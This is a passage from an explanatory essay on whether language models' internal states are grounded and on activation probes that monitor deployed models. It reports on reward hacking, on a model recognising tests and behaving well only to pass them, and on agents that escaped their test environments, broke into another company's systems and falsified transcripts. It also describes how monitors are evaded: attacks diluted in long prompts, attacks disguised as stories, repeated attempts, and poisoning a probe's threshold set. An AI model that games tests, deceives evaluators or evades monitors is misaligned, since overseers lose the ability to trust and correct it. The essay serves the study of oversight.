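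They repeated the experiment with photographs and dialogues about them. DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without any text, turned each photograph into vectors, which replaced the notes. For the mismatched scenes, an image generator repainted the part of the photograph that showed the object. The gain was smaller but again grew during training. After 300,000 steps, the researchers switched off the heads that drew at least 70% of their image information from the object's part of the picture. Surprisal rose from 7.69 to 8.96, compared with 8.11 when they switched off random heads. They found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model for images and text, but did not intervene on them.

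The experiment is a fair, if simple, test of Harnad's account, because the vectors are transformed versions of what a camera recorded. It is a weaker test of the selection account, because training rewarded the model for predicting the words people used. If people had regularly called a magazine a book, "book" would have been the right answer. Floridi and colleagues would not count this as grounding at all, because they regard pixels as representations too.

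### Colours and directions

Earlier studies tested whether models trained only on text arrange words in a way that matches perception. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They gave each word an average position in that space using an existing dataset in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples. For the 18 most common words, representational similarity analysis gave a rank correlation with the colour space of at most 0.26 for BERT, when the words appeared in ordinary sentences, and 0.23 for fastText's static word vectors. A linear probe for the colour coordinates had a selectivity of up to 0.76 for BERT and 0.72 for fastText.

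BERT encodes the colour space only slightly better than simple models do, although Abdou and colleagues say "markedly better". Word associations evidently contain most of the structure they found. On Williams's account, the result shows that the words match the colours, but not that the models use this match.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a few examples are enough to connect such a structure to a new setting. They showed models what "left" means in a grid drawn with text, then tested related words such as "right". The smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, also handled several concepts it had not been shown. They suggest that a model might get most of the structure from text and so need little further data to become grounded. But their grid was made of text, so the objection to the scene notes applies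 too.

### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models distinguish events that could happen from events that could not. It used sentences about, for example, chilling a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). The sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which found that people can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones even though they rate both as having almost no chance of happening.

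For each pair of categories, the researchers averaged the model's activations at the final full stop within each category and subtracted one average from the other. They then used the resulting direction to sort sentences from other datasets. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions sorted the sentences at least as well as the probability the model gave to each sentence. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality* puts their accuracy at roughly 85%, even for improbable and impossible events. Results were mixed for the six smaller models. Four of these were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, so their age may explain part of the difference.

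Word associations are a less likely explanation here than they were for colours. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so averaging static vectors would give the same result for both, but the directions reliably separated such pairs. They also worked well when the nonsensical sentence had the more closely related words. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsensical, while the same sentence with "traveler" in place of "microscope" is unlikely but possible. Using sentence probability to classify these pairs gave systematically wrong answers.

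The directions also reflect disagreement among people. The table gives the share of people who called an event possible and the share predicted from Gemma-2-9B.

| Someone is about to … | People | Prediction from directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
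| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

There is preliminary evidence that the models use these directions. When the researchers pushed Gemma-2-2B towards "impossible", its continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from items such as "spoon" to ones such as "song" and "video game". Continuations of other prompts changed much less.

The experiment shows that the models sort events much as people do, which is a narrower finding than the press report's claim that they "reverse-engineer" the causal constraints of the physical world. Testing whether the models track physics or people's expectations would require events on which the two differ. For example, if air resistance is ignored, a bullet fired horizontally over flat ground and one dropped from the same height take nearly the same time to land, which many people find hard to believe. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing the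 directions on controlled violations of physics, which would be a step towards such a test.

### An agent trained to act

Researchers can also compare a language model with a system whose words affect what it does. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained an agent in a simulated room to follow instructions such as "go to the red ball". Its word vectors started without meaning, and only training on actions shaped them. The researchers then compared how the agent and several language models represented the same 108 instructions.

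The agent's nearest-neighbour overlap with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, measured with 15 neighbours, was about 0.70. The overlap was 0.13 for random vectors and 0.83 to 0.93 between those language models. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared semantic structures.

The instructions themselves may explain most of this overlap. They combine six opening phrases, such as "go to" and "avoid", with three objects and six colours, so each instruction shares its opening phrase with 17 others. If two systems group the instructions by opening phrase and order them at random within each group, the expected overlap with k neighbours is k/17.

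| Neighbours compared | Agent and Llama | Agent and random vectors | Expected from shared opening phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The measured overlap is below this simple prediction at every size, so the scores give no evidence that the systems agree on anything finer than broad groups. Random vectors are too weak a baseline here. A better baseline would use the words that the instructions share.

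The agent is closer to what the selection account requires, because training shaped its word vectors according to their effect on behaviour. But training rewarded it for copying a demonstrator's actions, not for reaching the ball. Milano and Nolfi say their similarity measures don't assess causal grounding. Even if the agent's words are grounded, a similar arrangement of word vectors in Llama doesn't make Llama's words grounded.

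### What a truth direction tracks

"The city of Paris is in France" is true because of where Paris is. If one direction in a model's activations separated true statements from false ones on every subject, that would suggest the model's internal states track the facts. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes trained on some true and false statements can also classify others. Researchers have since tested whether these probes detect truth or something correlated with it.

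A probe might predict the labels from wording alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by predicting them from short sequences of letters and words, without a language model. This method reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on datasets comparing two numbers, so a probe's success on those datasets is little evidence that it detects more than wording. But when Garg trained the method on those datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, about chance, while the published probes reached 0.97. Wording therefore can't explain the best examples of transfer between datasets.

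A probe might instead detect which words belong together. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like the one about Paris and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probes almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. We would expect this if the probes detected that "Paris" and "Australia" don't go together. From the middle layers on, the probes handled negation correctly, so whether a probe seems to track truth can depend on its layer.

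The later probes, when trained on simple facts, worked poorly on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, while a probe trained on lists of only two cities reached 0.57. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Poulis and colleagues tested only models of two to nine billion parameters and did not check whether the models could judge the harder statements themselves.

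The model's knowledge also seems to matter. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a single truth direction with a full linear probe in small models. The single direction did worse relative to the probe when the model couldn't produce a larger share of the facts.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes trained on different tasks mostly point in nearly unrelated directions and fail on each other's tasks. They took this as evidence against a universal truth direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a common direction may exist even if training on one task doesn't find it. They found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction) generalised well to the others.

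Including fiction matters for grounding. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in a novel, but Frodo never existed. A probe that groups this sentence with facts about the boiling point of water tracks something broader than how the world is, such as agreement with an accepted source.

The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because these statements went against what the user expected. The score on this second test fits neither a probe for literal truth, which should score near 0, nor a probe for meeting the user's expectations, which should score near 1.

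A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. One direction can therefore separate true from false, or honest from dishonest, across these cases, but this doesn't show that the model has a single concept of truth, because the probe may have combined several narrower directions. An intervention on a smaller Llama model gives some support for this explanation. Adding narrow truth directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers on average, while adding the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use it.

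Probes that must choose between true and false can also mislead. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) found that these probes often labelled statements from a third category, "neither", as true or false with high confidence. A probe trained with all three categories did better.

*Social Priors* (2026) reports one of the best recent results. It fitted one truth direction to Qwen3-32B using statements about cities and translations, and then kept it fixed. In 15 models, the direction separated new true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. But when false positives were limited to 1%, it typically identified only half of the true statements.

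The study also applied the direction to models fine-tuned on text describing different "worlds". Negating a claim lowered its reading if the claim came from the model's own world and raised it if the claim came from one of three worlds the model rejected. This held in all 12 cases the researchers could test. The direction therefore follows what a model has been trained to accept, even when different models accept conflicting claims. This makes it useful for finding out what a model treats as true, but is evidence against the direction detecting truth itself.

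Even "treats as true" may be too strong a description. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes. If Poland's capital changed unnoticed, as in Williams's example, we would expect the direction to still mark "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as true.

### Whether an answer depends on the document

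An answer can be grounded in the software companies' sense even if the model ignored the document. If a brochure says that Paris is in France and a chatbot answers "France", the model may have relied on what it learned in training. To find out, one has to change the document and see whether the answer changes, as Wu and colleagues did with their scenes. Their measure can be adapted to documents:

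D = log P(answer | question, document) − log P(answer | question, altered document)

Suppose that "Belgium" has a probability of 0.6 when the brochure places Paris in Belgium and 0.001 when it places Paris in France. Then D = log(600), or 6.4, so this false answer depends heavily on the brochure. If "France", the true answer, has a probability of 0.98 with the correct brochure and 0.95 with the altered one, D is only 0.03. The correct brochure supports that answer, but the model would almost certainly have given it anyway.

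This calculation uses only the model's output probabilities. To measure grounding internally, researchers would look for attention heads that carry information from the relevant sentence to the answer, then switch them off. Wu and colleagues suggest that such heads could signal unreliability before the model writes anything. They cite evidence that many hallucinations come from misdirected attention in the middle layers.

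They did not test this on documents, and their method would need some changes to work there. They knew which scene word mattered, whereas the relevant sentence could be anywhere in a long document. They also calculated each head's influence from the loss on the correct word. A monitor without the correct answer would have to use the model's own answer, and could then show only where that answer came from. Even if the right sentence strongly influenced the answer, the model could have misinterpreted it.

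## Internal measurements in deployed models

Companies that run language models for the public measure activations mostly to catch people who use the models to do harm and, more recently, models that misbehave on their own. This is a simpler purpose than checking whether an answer depends on a document. Google has published the most detailed account, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini, its main language model. The results below come from research versions of the probes tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so the error rates may differ from those in production.

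### One score for a million tokens

A second language model could check every request, but one about as capable as the first could double the compute needed. A probe needs far less because it reuses activations the model computes anyway. Google's probes use the residual stream at one layer near the middle of the model, at every token of the user's prompt but not of the model's reply.

The probe then has to combine thousands of vectors into one score. The simplest way is to average the readings along a direction w:

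score = (w·x(1) + w·x(2) + … + w·x(n)) / n

Here x(j) is the activation at token j, and n is the number of tokens. As in logistic regression, the probe adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. If the probability is above a threshold, the company can block the request or take some other action.

Averaging readings across tokens works badly on long prompts. Suppose each of the ten tokens in a harmful request has a reading of 10, and every harmless token has a reading of −1. With ten harmless tokens around the request, the average is 4.5. With 990 harmless tokens, it is −0.89, and the prompt looks safe. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attacker can put the request anywhere among them.

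Kramár and colleagues compared several other designs:

- A moving average gives half its weight to the current token and half to the running average so far. The score is the highest value it reaches.
- An attention probe computes a weighted average in which the weights depend on the activations, so it can learn to ignore irrelevant tokens.
- A MultiMax probe has several learned directions, called heads. It takes the highest reading along each one and adds these up.
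- A rolling probe computes an attention-weighted average for every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

In the example, the rolling probe gives the request a score of 10 however long the prompt is. But taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If a harmless window had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, and windows were independent, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would set off the probe 59% of the time.

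The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers selected two for further tests, and both used something like MultiMax.

### Error rates

The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input. The harmless test prompts included ordinary coding requests, codebases averaging over 900,000 tokens, and questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Some attacks were short and direct, while others appeared inside a long codebase or emerged gradually over a conversation. The researchers also applied known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise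 attacks as part of a story.

The table gives percentages. The weighted error also covers the conversations and the questions that resemble attacks, and it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | False alarms: short coding prompts | False alarms: long code | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in long code | Missed: jailbreaks | Missed: stories | Weighted error |
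|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Rolling probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
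| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.1 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 38.5 | 38.14 |

The heavy weight on false alarms makes sense because attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In a million prompts, the rolling probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would point to a real attack.

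In these results, the best probes seem about as accurate as the larger language models. Kramár and colleagues say that their best probe outperforms all the language models, but Flash and Pro have slightly lower weighted errors than any probe, and the error bars are wide. The probes are also more than 10,000 times cheaper to run, which matters more to a company that has to check every request.

### Sending doubtful prompts to a language model

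Google's researchers also combined the two kinds of classifier in what they call a cascade. The probe scores every prompt. The system treats prompts with very low scores as harmless and those with very high scores as attacks. It sends the rest to a language model, which decides whether they are attacks.

When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, it had lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a setting that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt did better than Flash. Sending more prompts than the best share made the results worse, presumably because Flash's answers then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. The researchers found these best settings on the test data, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is. Most of the error bars also overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less clear than the saving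 in cost.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The probes' main weakness is distribution shift, when the inputs they receive differ from those they were trained on. Attention probes did very well in separate experiments on public datasets, where the training and test prompts were alike. In Google's own tests, the ordinary attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of those in long code. Training it on long prompts as well solved most of this problem but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling probe and AlphaEvolve's final probe got similar results without training on long prompts.

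Better designs helped less with other shifts. The rolling probe missed 26% of the attacks that emerged over a conversation, although its training data had included such conversations, and 42% of the attacks disguised as stories. The moving average missed only 14% of the story attacks, but it wrongly flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Disguised attacks were also hard for language models to detect, and Flash missed 21% of the story attacks.

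An attacker can also try more than once. If each story had an independent 42% chance of getting past the rolling probe, at least one of three would get through about 80% of the time. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They suggest combining probes with monitoring of a user's overall behaviour, which might detect the failed attempts.

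### Monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has also worked on probes for detecting misuse. A 2025 study there by Cunningham, Peng and others found that a cascade could get most of a language model's accuracy with little more compute than the probe alone. Kramár and colleagues took their moving average from this study. In a 2026 follow-up on jailbreak defences, Anthropic researchers used activations from every layer instead of one.

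More recently, Anthropic has begun using methods that describe activations in words. Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that the company runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment is reasonable, given how often natural language autoencoders produce false statements.

Anthropic also has a monitor that uses text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts Claude, after each response, to say whether the conversation involved a harmful request. This takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and can reuse the stored results. For Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of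 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. But since June the system has detected large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

Self-assessment is less suitable for catching a misbehaving model, because the model might not report its own misbehavior. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of a system that monitors the company's internal use of its models, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their effectiveness and limits poorly.

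### A signal for cheating

A model reward hacks when it earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted, for example by exploiting a bug in the program that grades its work. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for detecting this. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, including monitors of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

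Its researchers ran three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Their broad definition of reward hacking included copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as more serious cheating.

The researchers found the direction by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To see what it responds to, they looked for the internet texts with the highest readings. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. Another was about a program that was meant to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the images. Neither text is code, so the direction responds to more than programming patterns in the original examples.

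However, both texts mention cheating or gaming a measure, so some of the signal may come from vocabulary. Barenholtz's static word vectors could help test how much. The top examples also can't show whether the signal contributes to the cheating, just as they couldn't show which of Claude's two "green" features affected its answer. "Know" is therefore a strong word for what the researchers found.

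Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. Developers could use them to pause a run or to find badly designed tasks that encourage cheating, but would need to know how often the probes flag honest work. The benchmarks are a poor guide to this because at least half of their runs involved cheating.

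### Suppressing the signal for a test

Internal measurements can also help before a model's release. When Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. The paper is an outside account by researchers at Google DeepMind.

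Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations while the model worked. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would be cleaner, did no better than this simple method.

The result is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but the rate in real use may not be 8%. The subtraction only partly stopped the model from recognising tests, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower if the edit caused some of the misbehaviour in another way, and Nanda and colleagues stress how hard it is to rule out such side effects. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help to show whether the misbehaviour came from reduced test recognition or from a side effect. Noël's experiments with reworded prompts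 also give a reason to repeat the test with directions from other pairs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same problem in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 still lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Which conditions for grounding they meet

These monitors meet only some of the conditions for showing that a model's internal states are grounded, and they weren't built for that purpose. The Gemini probes show that activations carry information about whether a request is harmful. The experts' labels provide a declared standard, as in Quigley and Maynard's audit, and the error rates measure how far the probe's readings depart from it. But Google's probe produces the readout, not Gemini, so if the probe flags a student's question about the Equifax break-in, this doesn't show that Gemini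 misclassified the student as an attacker.

Google's results don't show whether Gemini itself uses the information that the filter detects. The filter can block a request either way. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment gives stronger evidence of use, because changing the activations changed what the model did, but it doesn't show what the signal is about or why training produced it.

The Gemini signal might track harm, or the words and tone that attackers tend to use. A request to find the weaknesses in a login page is legitimate if the user owns the page and may be a crime if not. The prompt may contain no evidence of who owns it, so an expert who labels the request has to guess from the wording, and the probe learns to assign similar labels. The probe can be useful as long as attackers keep writing in similar ways.

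The disguised attacks are a partial test, because they keep the harmful purpose and change the wording. The researchers checked that the model's responses to these prompts were harmful, so the model understood the requests well enough to help. The rolling probe still missed 42% of them. It therefore detects something narrower than harm, perhaps because it couldn't extract the information about harm at that layer, or perhaps because the model worked out how to help without representing the request as harmful.

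A signal for "this is a test" has a similar limit. If testers replay a real conversation word for word, the model computes the same activations as it did with the real user. The signal can therefore only track clues that usually accompany tests, such as an unrealistic story. On the selection account, the signal could still represent tests and be wrong about the replay, but only if training had given it the function of detecting tests. An auditor can try to reduce the effect of those clues without settling whether the signal represents tests.

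### Who can take the readings

Outsiders can try to repeat Goodfire's measurements on the three open models, but people who study closed models can usually only ask them questions in text, and sometimes can't do even that.

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either. The agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, and METR couldn't rule out that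 it had missed better forgeries.

Henry found no mention of activations in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. Recording activations during the incident would have given investigators a second source of evidence that was harder for the agents to edit. But Henry accepts that the tools for interpreting activations in such a complex episode are still immature, so it is uncertain how much the recordings would have revealed.

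Outside evaluators have recently gained more access at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's August report for METR, was done under older terms. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, though it removed nothing.

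On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require them to leave out some sensitive information.

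That right had a large effect on the first published assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made these cuts and whether the findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

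Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying for this work although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

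An evaluator with access like an employee's could do much more than read transcripts. But to check a monitor independently, they would need permission to record activations, choose the test prompts and publish the error rates. The general promise of access doesn't guarantee permission for any of these.

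## Whether a reading stays valid after release

A monitor's error rate applies to one version of a model, with one mix of inputs and one hardware setup. Providers change all three, so a monitor that worked at launch can become less accurate even if no one changes the monitor itself.

### The same ranking with more false alarms

Suppose a company wants its probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold has to be 2.33. The company then updates the model, and every score rises by 0.5. With the threshold unchanged, the probe now flags 3.4% of harmless prompts, because those that used to score above 1.83 now score above 2.33. Over a million harmless prompts, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 34,000.

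AUROC stays the same because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order. The table also assumes that harmful prompts have a mean score of 3 and the same spread.

| Change in every score | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |

The downward shift is harder to notice. The company would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the monitor had improved.

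### Old probes on new models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far real updates move the false-alarm rate. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold at 1% false alarms, and applied the same probe and threshold to the next version of the model. They studied 16 public updates to models of up to nine billion parameters, in two groups. The first group contained seven updates to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Six of these turned the base model into a chat model, and one replaced the base version of Llama 3 with that of Llama 3.1. The second group contained nine updates, eight of them to models that already followed instructions. They tested two of the 16 updates on a second set of prompts as well, for 18 tests in all.

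The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows five of the tests.

| Update | False-alarm rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
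| Llama 3 to 3.1, base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, chat | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% on average. The multiple is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data. In the last row, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, although its AUROC barely changed.

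Nine of the ten increases came from updates to base models, eight of them in the first group. Shire and Kim had no written rule for choosing that group, and they gave its chat models raw text without the usual formatting. They chose the second group by a rule fixed in advance. Its one update to a base model failed, and so did two of its eight other updates. Those eight are a better guide for a provider whose model is already a chatbot, though they are too few for a reliable failure rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which compared probe directions across training stages of the OLMo models, also suggests that the first step away from a base model matters most. The directions at the later stages had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 to 0.83 with the base model's direction.

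Studies that rely on AUROC can miss the problem. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that storing a model's weights at lower precision rarely harmed a probe, but fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes in the later study needed attention.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also used AUROC and concluded that auditors can reuse probes. In four model families, further training rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027. The old direction can still separate the two groups well after such a rotation. At 35 degrees, it keeps cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation if only the rotation matters. These results are good evidence that the information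 remains after further training, but not that the old threshold still works.

### Checking with harmless prompts

After an update, a provider can run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and see how many cross the threshold. This measures the false-alarm rate directly and needs no new labels. Shire and Kim also tested a version that uses only the average score μ and the standard deviation σ, before (0) and after (1) the update:

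G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Here T is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. G estimates the ratio of the new false-alarm rate to the old one, and the check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, G is 3.4. If the update had also increased the spread of the scores by a fifth, the false-alarm rate would have been 6.4%, so the check has to track both the mean and the spread.

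Shire and Kim compared this check with one based on Duan's AUROC criteria, using 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. They counted a probe as damaged if its false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count of false alarms | 94% | 89% |
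| General test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

The AUROC check fails because most updates move the scores of harmless and harmful prompts together. The general test is triggered by changes that have little effect near the threshold. Even the direct count is sometimes wrong, probably because only about ten of the 1,000 stored prompts score above a 1% threshold, so the count varies a lot by chance.

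The repair is simple too. When Shire and Kim recalculated the threshold from the stored prompts' new scores, false alarms returned to within 2% of the target rate on average. Recalculating the threshold doesn't restore detection to its earlier level, though. For the Mistral model in the first row of the table, the probe then caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

Nobody else should be able to edit the stored set. With a 1% threshold, ten of 1,000 stored prompts score above it, so an attacker who replaces ten stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones can push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt in the set. In the tests, the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts after this attack.

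Duan had proposed a different repair that maps the new activations back onto the old ones. It restored AUROC in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tested two such maps, the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests of one map and 13 of 27 tests of the other. A provider who uses this repair therefore still has to check the threshold.

Training a model against a monitor can also weaken the monitor. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a probe held fixed during such training ended up flagging no harmful completions.

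### When the inputs change

A threshold can also fail when the prompts change, even if the model stays the same. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then tested them on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged about 20% of these. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms closer to the target, but also showed that the detectors mostly missed some kinds of attack despite a high AUROC. When Kramár and colleagues tested the Gemini probes, they allowed for such differences by choosing thresholds on one kind of traffic and measuring errors on another.

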